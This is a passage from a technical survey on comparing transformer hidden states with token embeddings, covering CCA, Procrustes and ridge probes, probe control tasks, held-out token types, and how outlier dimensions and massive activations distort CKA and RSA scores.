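This test only requires the right layer to score higher than the others, so a measure could pass with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 for every pair. Passing is therefore not enough to show that a measure is suitable for comparing a layer with the embedding table, or how to interpret a score of 0.6 between the embeddings and layer 6. Other tests rank the measures differently. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites benchmarks by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt in which the distance remaining after the best-fitting rotation consistently outperformed both PWCCA and linear CKA.

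Still, CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing separately trained networks, according to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of attempts to make models forget some of their training data. The study compared models that were supposed to forget the data with models retrained without it. CKA and SVCCA gave similar profiles across layers, but the two groups of models looked more alike under SVCCA, so the forgetting seemed more successful by that measure.

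### Following tokens through a Transformer

The best-known use of PWCCA on token representations predates most of today's language models. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer models of width 512 on the same text, one to translate, one to predict the next word, and one to fill in masked words, as BERT does. They used more than 100,000 token occurrences, far more than the models' width, so the width theorem did not apply.

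The training objective affected the representations much more than the random initialization did. At the same depth, the translation and masked-word models had representations closer to each other than to those of the next-word model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because the translation and masked-word models process the whole sentence and mainly represent the current token, while the next-word model has to predict the next one.

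They also measured how much each layer changes its input by comparing neighbouring layers. The changes became steadily smaller towards the top in the translation model, but not in the other two. Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones in the translation and next-word models, although the difference faded in the upper layers of the next-word model. In the masked-word model, rare tokens seemed to need larger changes towards the top, where the model has to reconstruct the word.

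These step sizes don't measure how far a late layer is from the embeddings. Five small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one, and a later layer can reverse an earlier change. Voita and colleagues used other methods to test whether token identity survives. They sorted the hidden states of common words into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a state's cluster gives about its token. This information fell sharply with depth in the next-word model and less sharply in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers.

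The fall is consistent with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that hidden states in GPT-2-like models determine their input, because the clusters discard fine differences between states. The estimate shows whether states of the same token still lie close together. Voita and colleagues checked this more directly in a second test. For each chosen word, they mixed 1,000 of its hidden states with 9,000 from the ten words nearest to it in the embedding table, and measured how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The results followed much the same pattern. So in the next-word model, words that start out close together become harder to tell apart by distance, a change that PWCCA would ignore if a linear map could reverse it.

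### CCA in current work

Studies from 2026 still use CCA on language models, sometimes only as a check, as Usama and Chang do with SVCCA alongside CKA. The number of components kept varies widely. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) kept the top 64 or 128 and found consistently high scores between models that turn whole texts into single vectors. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) is closer to a token comparison because each row is a word. It kept ten components and compared the final-layer states of the same words in two contexts, such as with and without a blank image. Keeping a small, fixed number of components avoids the forced overlap as long as the word list is much longer than that number. But the score then covers only the broadest contrasts between words and may miss finer distinctions.

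The choice of summary matters just as much. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), which compares selected neurons across models, reports the first canonical correlation as its main score and the mean as a second one. The first correlation is by definition the highest, so one shared direction is enough for a perfect score, and both damaged toy layers would get 1. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) adds up Fisher-transformed correlations, $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$. The transform turns 0.5 into 0.55 and 0.99 into 2.65, so one correlation of 0.99 counts almost as much as five correlations of 0.5. A forced correlation of exactly 1 would make the total infinite.

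The closest parallel to comparing embeddings with later layers comes from speech. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* uses PWCCA to compare each Transformer layer with the local audio features that enter the first one, to see how much context changes those features. The same design would work for text with token embeddings in place of the audio features, although every written "bank" has the same embedding, while the audio features vary between recordings of the word.

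## Learned linear maps between hidden states and embeddings

CCA transforms both the embeddings and the hidden states to make them correlate as highly as possible, whereas a learned map transforms only the hidden states. It predicts an embedding for each token, so researchers can measure the prediction's distance from the correct row of the embedding table and check whether another row is closer.

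### From rotations to affine probes

The strictest common fit, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the matrix $Q$ that brings the hidden states as close as possible to the embeddings:

$$\min_{Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\max_{Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I}\mathrm{tr}\big(Q^{\mathsf T}Y^{\mathsf T}X\big)$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$, because rotating the hidden states doesn't change their lengths. The solution uses the singular value decomposition $Y^{\mathsf T}X = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations (or reflections) and $\Sigma$ has the singular values $\sigma_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace becomes $\sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii}$, with $Z=V^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}U$. Since $Z$ is also a rotation (or reflection), none of its entries can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when $Z$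 is the identity matrix. The best rotation is therefore $Q=UV^{\mathsf T}$.

If the map may also multiply all the hidden states by one number, the share of the embeddings' variance that it explains is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i\big)^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2\,\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

For the toy layer that swaps "bank" and "loan", this share is 0.81, compared with a CKA of 0.99. CKA uses the same singular values but squares each one before adding them, so the largest directions count for more. The Procrustes score is 1 only if the layer kept the geometry of the embeddings exactly, apart from overall scale.

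Unrestricted least squares allows any matrix $B$, and the best one is $(Y^{\mathsf T}Y)^{-1}Y^{\mathsf T}X$. Since $B$ can undo stretching, the fit tests whether the embeddings are linearly recoverable. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\kappa$ on large entries:

$$B=(Y^{\mathsf T}Y+\kappa I)^{-1}Y^{\mathsf T}X$$

The ridge penalty multiplies the least-squares prediction from the $i$-th principal component of the hidden states by $\lambda_Y^i/(\lambda_Y^i+\kappa)$. This barely changes the contribution of high-variance components and nearly removes that of very low-variance ones. Ridge regression therefore tests whether the embeddings can be recovered from directions in which the hidden states still vary appreciably.

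An affine probe is a linear map plus a fixed offset. If the matrices are centred, the least-squares offset is zero, so the offset only matters for uncentred vectors or for fits that minimise something other than squared error.

The table shows the share of variance explained for two layers. Both copy the toy embeddings exactly except in the low-variance direction, which one layer multiplies by ten and the other divides by ten.

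| Fit | Low-variance direction × 10 | Low-variance direction ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes with overall scale | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Ridge, $\kappa = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Least squares, with or without offset | 1 | 1 |

Every embedding can be recovered from either layer, but only least squares gives both layers a perfect score. Ridge regression loses the direction that the second layer shrank, because recovering it would take large entries in $B$, which ridge penalizes.

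Maps with more free parameters also make accidental matches easier. At a width of 768, a rotation has 294,528 free parameters, a general matrix has 589,824, and an affine map has 768 more than that.

### Predicting embeddings from hidden states, or the reverse

Fitting $X \approx YB$ shows whether the embedding can be recovered from the hidden state, while fitting $Y \approx XA$ shows how much of the hidden state is a linear function of the embedding. The two results can differ greatly for the same layer.

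In the earlier illustration for GPT-2 small, the embedding makes up 1/13 of the hidden state's squared length after layer 6. If we assume again that the embeddings vary in only ten directions, while the layers' updates spread over all 768, only a small part of the updates falls in those ten. The hidden states therefore predict about 86 per cent of the embeddings' variance, which makes the token easy to recover. The embeddings predict only 1/13, or 8 per cent, of the hidden states' variance, because most of the hidden state comes from the layers' updates.

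With one row per occurrence, context also limits the second fit. Any function of the embedding must give the same prediction for both occurrences of "bank", so for the earlier hidden states, (9, 1) and (5, 7), the best prediction is their average, which misses each by about 3.6. Comparing the fit with a prediction from each type's average hidden state separates this unavoidable error from any error caused by a nonlinear relation. Averaging each type's occurrences before fitting removes the limit, but then the score no longer measures how much of an individual hidden state comes from context.

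Later layers read the residual stream through their own matrices, so a high score for $X \approx YB$ supports the claim that the embedding is still available to them, but not the claim that the hidden state is mostly the embedding.

### Explained variance and nearest-neighbour lookup

The usual score for a fitted map is the share of variance explained, $R^2 = 1-\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2/\lVert X\rVert_F^2$. The other common score is lookup accuracy, the fraction of predicted embeddings whose nearest row in the embedding table belongs to the right token.

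A layer can score high on explained variance but low on lookup. If a layer kept only the direction that separates money words from numbers, a linear map would explain 90 per cent of the variance in the toy table. But the map would predict (1.5, 1.5) for both "bank" and "loan", so lookup could do no better than chance at choosing between them.

In high dimensions, the more common mismatch is accurate lookup with low explained variance. Suppose a map explains only 10 per cent of the variance in a table of 50,000 random embeddings of width 768. The cosine between a prediction and its target is then typically $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32. The cosine with an unrelated row is typically about 0.036 in size, and even the best of the wrong rows only reaches about 0.15, so lookup would succeed almost every time. Lookup is harder in real tables, where "Nissan" has close neighbours such as "Mazda", but it can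 still succeed when much of the variance is unexplained. Lookup tests only whether tokens are still distinguishable after the map, so explained variance is needed to measure how much of their arrangement the map recovers.

Lookup is also easier with fewer candidates. With only 58 tokens to choose from, the highest cosine with a wrong token in this example falls to about 0.08, so a much weaker prediction is enough to find the right one.

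### Recovering BERT's inputs

For each layer of BERT, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map without an offset and a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units to predict the input vectors from the hidden states. They then looked up each predicted vector among the input vectors of the same passage. Passages averaged 58 tokens, so random guessing would be right 1.7 per cent of the time.

Without a map, hidden states stayed close to their own inputs up to layer 4, after which the identification rate fell steadily. With a linear map and cosine lookup, Brunner and colleagues still identified 93 per cent of tokens at layer 12. They also report that the error rate at each layer was lower than the share of tokens for which some other input had more influence on the hidden state. That share was 18 per cent at layer 6, so the identification rate there was above 82 per cent. *Word Recovery in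 Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) uses no learned map and decodes hidden states directly with the input embedding table.

Cosine lookup worked better than Euclidean lookup, and Brunner and colleagues conjecture that BERT encodes most of a token's identity in the angle of the vector. Part of the difference could come from the fitting. Maps that minimise squared error produce predictions that are too short, and a short vector tends to be closest to short candidates in Euclidean distance.

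They also tested each map on layers it had not been trained on. The linear map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70 per cent of tokens at layers 11 and 12, whereas the map trained on layer 12 identified 94 per cent at its own layer and even more at most earlier ones. A plausible explanation is that a map trained on layer 12 has to ignore directions that vary heavily with context, which does little harm at earlier layers, where those directions carry less context. A map trained on layer 1 does not have to ignore them. If this is right, some directions hold token identity from the first layer to the last, which is stronger evidence of preservation than twelve separate maps that each work on their own layer.

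Brunner and colleagues also estimated how much each input affects a hidden state. They computed the gradient of the hidden state with respect to every input vector, then divided the size of the gradient for the token's own input by the total for all inputs. The token's median share was 30.6 per cent after layer 1, 14.4 per cent after layer 6 and 10.7 per cent after layer 12. These shares measure sensitivity, so they cannot be compared with shares of variance. They still fit the pattern in the GPT-2 illustration, where a token is easy to recover from a hidden state that mostly depends on other things.

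The 93 per cent rate reflects more than the survival of token embeddings, because the target also includes the segment and position vectors. Every candidate in a passage has a different position vector, so a map that recovered only the position could in principle always pick the right one. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3, and conclude that BERT doesn't rely on position alone to keep track of tokens. That is reasonable, but their passages are pairs of sentences that often paraphrase each other, so many words appear twice. In one pair, both sentences contain "pie business", and the two copies of "pie" have the same token embedding, so a map can tell them apart only by segment or position. A rate of 93 per cent would be hard to reach unless some of that information had also survived.

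### Token identity at mid-depth in newer models

A more direct test uses the embedding table itself as the target. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained an affine probe for each layer of several models. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two models trained to produce text embeddings, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. For a hidden state $h$, the probe gives each vocabulary entry $v$ the score

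$$s_v=\cos\big(Wh+b,\;e_v\big)$$

where $e_v$ is that entry's row in the input table. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the right token's score the highest in the whole vocabulary, and leaves the table unchanged. The text came from Wikipedia articles, cut into sequences of 50 tokens, with typically at most 3,000 sequences in each split.

The probes identified tokens very well in the earliest layers. Accuracy then fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, at roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the depth according to Rizwan and colleagues. It partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the output. Layers therefore do not seem to steadily replace words with meanings.

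Li and Subramani (2025) ran a closely related test in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. They used ridge regression to predict a word's lexeme, or base form, such as "walk" for "walked". The target was a one-hot vector with one entry per lexeme, so the test did not use the embedding matrix. The table shows the percentage of English test words whose lexeme the regression predicted correctly, for six of their 25 models.

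| Model | Start | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

Gemma and Qwen show the dip and partial recovery that Rizwan and colleagues describe. The older models show only a decline, and Llama shows almost no dip, so the dip may not be a general feature of transformers. Li and Subramani solved for their matrix exactly, whereas Rizwan and colleagues trained theirs step by step, so the dip is unlikely to result from a failure in training the matrix.

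The starting accuracies are below 100 per cent partly because Li and Subramani took the hidden state of the last token when a word had several. If that token is an ending that many words share, it doesn't identify the lexeme until attention adds information from the earlier tokens. This may be why accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rises over the first quarter of the layers.

Li and Subramani also predicted grammatical form, such as past tense or plural. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 96.3 per cent at mid-depth, where lexeme accuracy was lowest. They note that the comparison isn't quite fair, since there are far more lexemes than grammatical forms and rare lexemes cause most of the errors. Lexeme accuracy was also lower when they used the attention output instead of the residual stream, at roughly 20 to 40 per cent in the middle layers compared with 60 to 90 per cent. One would expect this if the residual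 stream still carried information about the token while attention mostly added context.

### Sentences that share words but not meaning

If individual tokens are hard to identify at mid-depth, the words in a sentence might also have less influence on its representation there. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with triplets of sentences. In one triplet, the anchor is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", the paraphrase begins "Individuals are positioned close to a table", and the distractor is the anchor with "open" changed to "closed". A layer passes a triplet if its representations of the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to that of the distractor. If the distances were unrelated to the sentences, a layer would pass about a third of the triplets.

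They represented each sentence by the average of its tokens' hidden states or by the last token's hidden state, scaled to length 1. The sentences came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements (125,000 triplets), and SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions (4,752 triplets). Failures occurred throughout the models but were most frequent in the middle layers, where the probes were also worst at identifying tokens. Only later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the second half of the network. The two text-embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different person or place. They did poorly on SugarCrepe++ when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as inside and outside.

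The two results are compatible. To identify a token, a linear map must separate it from every other vocabulary entry, but two sentences can be close together whether or not their words can be recovered this way. The distractor shares eight of its nine words with the anchor, in the same positions, so a model whose representations change only slightly when its input changes slightly will place the two sentences close together. A failed triplet therefore shows that wording still dominates the distances between sentences. It doesn't show that the embedding table's distances have survived, since the test never uses the table.

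Rizwan and colleagues found a practical effect in BERTScore, which rates summaries by comparing hidden states. They used a language model to help write distractors that reused a document's words but had an unrelated meaning. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as high as the real summary in 64 per cent of 500 examples.

### Whether the map creates the match

The main objection to learned maps is that training could itself produce the reported match. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently flexible probe (a small model that predicts some property from hidden states) can learn any task from it with enough data. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states in GPT-like models, so these models meet that condition, and success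 with an unrestricted probe would mean very little.

Hewitt and Liang propose control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assign each word type a random label, use that label for all its occurrences, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are random, the probe can only predict them by memorising each word type's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

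They tried this with part-of-speech tags on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear map on the real tags, but it could also memorise nearly all the random ones. This supports using linear maps, though they can memorise too, as the linear map's 71.2 per cent accuracy on random labels shows. The ranking of layers can also depend on the score used. ELMo's first layer beat the second by 0.6 points in accuracy but trailed it by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there.

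Selectivity in this form is a problem for studies of token identity, because a probe must identify the word to predict its random label, and word identity is what these studies are meant to measure. The lexeme and the random label both depend almost entirely on the word form, so similar accuracies are to be expected even if word identity is perfectly preserved. This could explain why lexeme selectivity in BERT-Base was only 9 to 13 points at the five depths that Li and Subramani report, though they conclude that high lexeme accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations.

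*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related criticism. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, although other tests in the study suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone, since the representation may already contain what the task requires.

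A better control for a map into the embedding table is to keep one target per type but shuffle the targets, so that "Nissan" has to map to the embedding of "seven", for instance. The shuffled table is just as easy to memorise as the real one, but it has lost the relation between similar words and similar vectors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles its targets too, averages over ten repetitions, and reports a score suited to regression:

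$$\mathrm{PER}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

If a map leaves 40 per cent of the variance unexplained with the real table and 50 per cent with the shuffled one, the relative error reduction is 0.2.

Controls can also target properties other than the word, such as its position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states succeed when researchers patch them into a model. Success depends partly on position, so one of its controls gives all the states at a position the same random label. A similar control in the BERT experiment would have shown how much of the 93 per cent a map could get from position alone.

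### Holding out token types

Splitting the data by occurrence lets the same word appear in both training and test data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the risk that a probe may merely learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb". A map to embeddings can likewise learn where to send hidden states that look like "walk".

A linear map can achieve high lookup rates on words from its training data even when the arrangement of the hidden states is unrelated to that of the embeddings. Suppose 5,000 types each have a single hidden state of width 768, and their targets are random vectors unrelated to those states. Least squares will still explain about 768/5,000, or 15 per cent, of the targets' variance in the training data. The cosine between a prediction and its own target is then about 0.39, whereas the best of the wrong targets reaches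 only about 0.14, so lookup over all 5,000 types is nearly perfect. Lookup would also work well for new occurrences of the same words if context changed their hidden states only slightly.

The solution is to split the vocabulary so that, for example, all occurrences of "Nissan" go into the test data and all those of "Mazda" into the training data. The map then has to predict the right vector for "Nissan" using only what it learned from other words. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. With held-out types that share is zero, so memorising does not help, and any success above chance must come from structure that the hidden states and embeddings have in common.

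None of the three studies of token identity reports such a split.

| Study | Map | Target | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | Linear, and a small neural network | Token + segment + position vector | By sentence, ten repetitions |
| Li and Subramani | Ridge, and a small neural network | One-hot lexeme | Stratified by dataset |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Affine | Row of the input embedding table | Separate text for training and testing |

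Splitting the data by sentence prevents a map from memorising particular contexts, but words such as "the" will still appear in both the training and test sets. The studies therefore show that token identity is linearly readable from hidden states to varying degrees, but leave open whether those states preserve the arrangement of the embedding table. Li and Subramani could not have held out lexemes, because one-hot targets don't relate a lexeme absent from training to the others. Maps into the embedding table don't have this limitation, so Rizwan and colleagues' probe could be retrained on part of the vocabulary and tested on the rest.

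The training loss includes a small penalty, $10^{-6}\lVert W-I\rVert_F^2$, meant to keep the matrix $W$ close to the identity. It is probably too weak to stop memorisation. At a width of 4,000, replacing the identity with a random rotation would add only about 0.008 to the loss, while doubling the probability of the right token lowers it by 0.69.

Variants of the same word, perhaps including inflected forms such as "walk" and "walked", should be kept on the same side of the split between training and held-out types. For example, a vocabulary may contain "Nissan" with and without a leading space, and if one version is in the training data, the other isn't really new. The lookup should also include the training types among its candidates. Otherwise, if "Mazda" is a training type, a map that sends "Nissan" exactly to "Mazda" could still get credit for finding "Nissan", because "Nissan" could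 be the nearest remaining candidate.

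## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Many transformers have hidden-state dimensions with very large values. Distances and dot products include every dimension, so a single one of these can determine an RSA or CKA score almost by itself. A learned map, however, can ignore any dimension that doesn't help it predict the token embeddings.

### Extreme values in a few dimensions

An outlier dimension has a much larger mean or variance than the others. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, dimension 667 has a mean of 180, while the other dimensions have a mean of about −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports these figures and calls such dimensions "rogue". *BERT Busters* (2021) found outlier dimensions in six BERT-family models and four other transformers, including GPT-2.

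A massive activation is an extreme value that occurs at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, they found these values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or newline. They counted a value as massive if it was above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median size. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used the same criterion in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Even one such value raises the variance of its dimension. For example, if a dimension is 100 at one token in a hundred and zero at the rest, its variance is 99.

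Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much single dimensions contribute to cosine similarity. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in sequences of 128, through four models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions each, and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. Cosine is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension $i$ has an average contribution:

$$CC_i = \mathrm{mean}_{(u,v)}\ \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

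The contributions add up to the average cosine between random tokens. A high average means the vectors point in similar directions, which is called anisotropy. The table shows one late layer of each model, along with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% |
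| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% |

When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine similarity, that average was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Anisotropy in these models therefore comes mostly from a few dimensions.

A high average cosine would do little harm to RSA if the dimension added the same amount to every pair, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. So they also tested whether one dimension determines how the cosines differ between pairs. They computed the cosines of the same pairs with and without the largest contributor, and squared the correlation between the two lists. At BERT's embedding layer, $r^2$ was 0.999, so removing the dimension changed almost nothing. At layer 11 it was 0.046, so the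 cosines computed with all 768 dimensions were almost unrelated to those computed without that one.

Euclidean distance was less sensitive than cosine to the removal of a single dimension. At BERT's layer 6, removing the highest-variance dimension left an $r^2$ of 0.988 for distances, whereas removing the largest contributor to cosine left 0.343 for cosines. An offset common to all tokens doesn't change the distances between them, so much of the trouble with cosine in BERT's middle layers probably comes from one dimension's large mean. At layer 11, the $r^2$ for distances was only 0.434, so variance matters there too.

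Abnar and colleagues found a low RSA score of 0.35 between BERT's first and last layers, but that score may partly reflect a single dimension of the last layer. They correlated cosines, and the last layer's cosines with that dimension removed correlate with the original ones at an $r^2$ of only 0.213.

### How massive activations arise

Which dimensions become extreme seems to be random. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. The copies had none of their three largest dimensions in common. Within one model, the same dimensions stay extreme from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward. The Adam optimiser is probably why extreme values line up with single coordinates at all, as discussed earlier.

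The size of massive activations depends on weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. When McClendon and colleagues continued training a small model without it, the overall scale of the activations kept growing. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters. Its largest activation was 3,818 when trained with weight decay and 12,275 when trained without it.

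Sun, Canziani and colleagues also traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers, usually feed-forward ones, add the extreme values to the residual stream. Later sublayers add very little to those dimensions, so the values persist until sublayers near the end cancel them by adding values of the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and feed-forward sublayers, the extreme values appear at the 14th and disappear at the 70th and 72nd.

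The first token sets off this process because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, which pushes it towards the direction that the feed-forward part amplifies. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary entry in first position and found massive activations for 98.4 to 99.9 per cent of entries, depending on the model. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Full stops and newlines can behave the same way because they attend mainly to themselves in early layers.

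Researchers still disagree about the details. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single input dimension of one feed-forward part controls massive activations. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, the first token had a value of 8.8 in this dimension and values below 2 in absolute value in all others. Random inputs also produced massive activations when their largest entry was in this dimension, but not when it was in either of two others. Mao and colleagues also report that Sun, Canziani and colleagues' approximation, which treats the feed-forward part's activation function as nearly linear, holds in only one of six models.

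Massive activations may not always originate in a single layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that they emerge in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. In either case, the embedding table comes before these activations appear and most of the middle layers contain them, which is what matters for similarity scores.

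### An exact copy with one added dimension

Suppose the token embeddings have 768 uncorrelated dimensions, each with variance 1. A layer copies them all exactly and adds one dimension, unrelated to the embeddings, with variance $v$. (A real layer would keep the same width, but the extra dimension makes the arithmetic simpler.) *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) writes CKA in terms of covariance matrices $C$, which gives

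$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert C_{XY}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert C_{XX}\rVert_F\,\lVert C_{YY}\rVert_F}=\frac{768}{\sqrt{768}\,\sqrt{768+v^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{768}{768+v^2}}$$

With $v = 100$, CKA is 0.27, even though every embedding is still present in its original coordinates. The added dimension holds only 12 per cent of the variance, but CKA squares the variances, so the outlier contributes 10,000 and all the other dimensions together contribute 768. An outlier with a variance of 28, or 3.5 per cent of the total, lowers CKA to 0.70.

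RSA gives the same 0.27 if the entries are normally distributed and we take the Pearson correlation between squared distances. A squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in each dimension, and the variance of each term grows with the square of that dimension's variance, as in CKA.

Regression counts each variance only once. The embeddings predict $768/(768+v) = 0.88$ of the hidden states' variance. The hidden states predict the embeddings perfectly, since a linear map can give the outlier a weight of zero. CCA also gives a perfect score because all 768 canonical correlations are 1.

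The SVCCA score barely changes at $v = 100$, where the 99 per cent threshold keeps the outlier and nearly all the other directions. At $v = 100{,}000$, the outlier holds 99.2 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA keeps only that direction. The score is then zero because the outlier is uncorrelated with the embeddings. A variance this large is plausible, since a dimension that takes the value 3,818 once in every 128 tokens and is otherwise close to zero has a variance of about 113,000.

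### Two layers that have only the outlier in common

The error can also go the other way. Take two layers that each have one dimension of variance 100 and 768 dimensions of variance 1. The large dimension is identical in both layers, and all the others are unrelated. CKA is then

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+768}=0.93$$

The table shows what each measure gives in both cases when there are many more tokens than dimensions. "Earlier" means the embeddings in the first case and one of the two layers in the second.

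| Measure | Exact copy plus outlier, $v=100$ | Exact copy plus outlier, $v=100{,}000$ | Only outlier in common, $v=100$ | Only outlier in common, $v=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | 0.0003 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| RSA, squared distances | 0.27 | 0.0003 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes with overall scale | 0.88 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| $R^2$, later vectors from earlier | 0.88 | 0.008 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
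| $R^2$, earlier vectors from later | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent | 0.99 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Comparisons between the embedding table and a layer are the most likely to score too low, because the hidden states have an outlier that the table usually lacks. Timkey and van Schijndel found no dominant dimension at the embedding layer of GPT-2, BERT or XLNet, and massive activations appear only after the first few layers. A plot of CKA against depth could therefore drop sharply at the layer where massive activations appear, stay low through the middle and recover near the end, even if the layers had done nothing else to the embeddings.

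That shape resembles the dip in token identification that Rizwan and colleagues reported at middle depths. Outliers are a weaker explanation for their result, though, because an affine probe can learn to give a few dimensions little or no weight.

Between two middle layers, the score is more likely to be too high. The residual stream carries the same extreme values from one layer to the next, so both matrices contain them, and the score can stay near 1 while the rest of each vector changes. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) showed this effect directly in image classifiers. It found long runs of layers with high CKA scores between them, all dominated by a similar first principal component. Removing this component nearly eliminated the block of high scores.

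### Centring and dropping tokens

Centring removes a dimension's large mean, which seems to be the main problem for cosine similarity in BERT's middle layers. It doesn't reduce variance, so it has no effect on the worked cases, where every dimension already has a mean of zero.

It also does almost nothing about a massive activation at one token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that such a token forces a dominant direction on the whole matrix. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest singular value satisfies

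$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\alpha R$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. In six models, the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, at which point a single direction held nearly all the squared length.

The theorem is about uncentred vectors, but centring does little to reduce the effect of an extreme value. If only one of $n$ tokens has an extreme value in a dimension, that dimension keeps $1-1/n$ of its squared length after centring, or 99.2 per cent for 128 tokens. Centring can also make unrelated tokens look similar under cosine, because the extreme value shifts the mean that is subtracted from every token. A value of 3,818 at one token in 128 raises the mean by about 30, so centring shifts every ordinary token by about −30 in that dimension. If the ordinary tokens' vectors otherwise have 768 entries with variance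 1, and so a length of about 28, two unrelated tokens then have a cosine of about 0.54.

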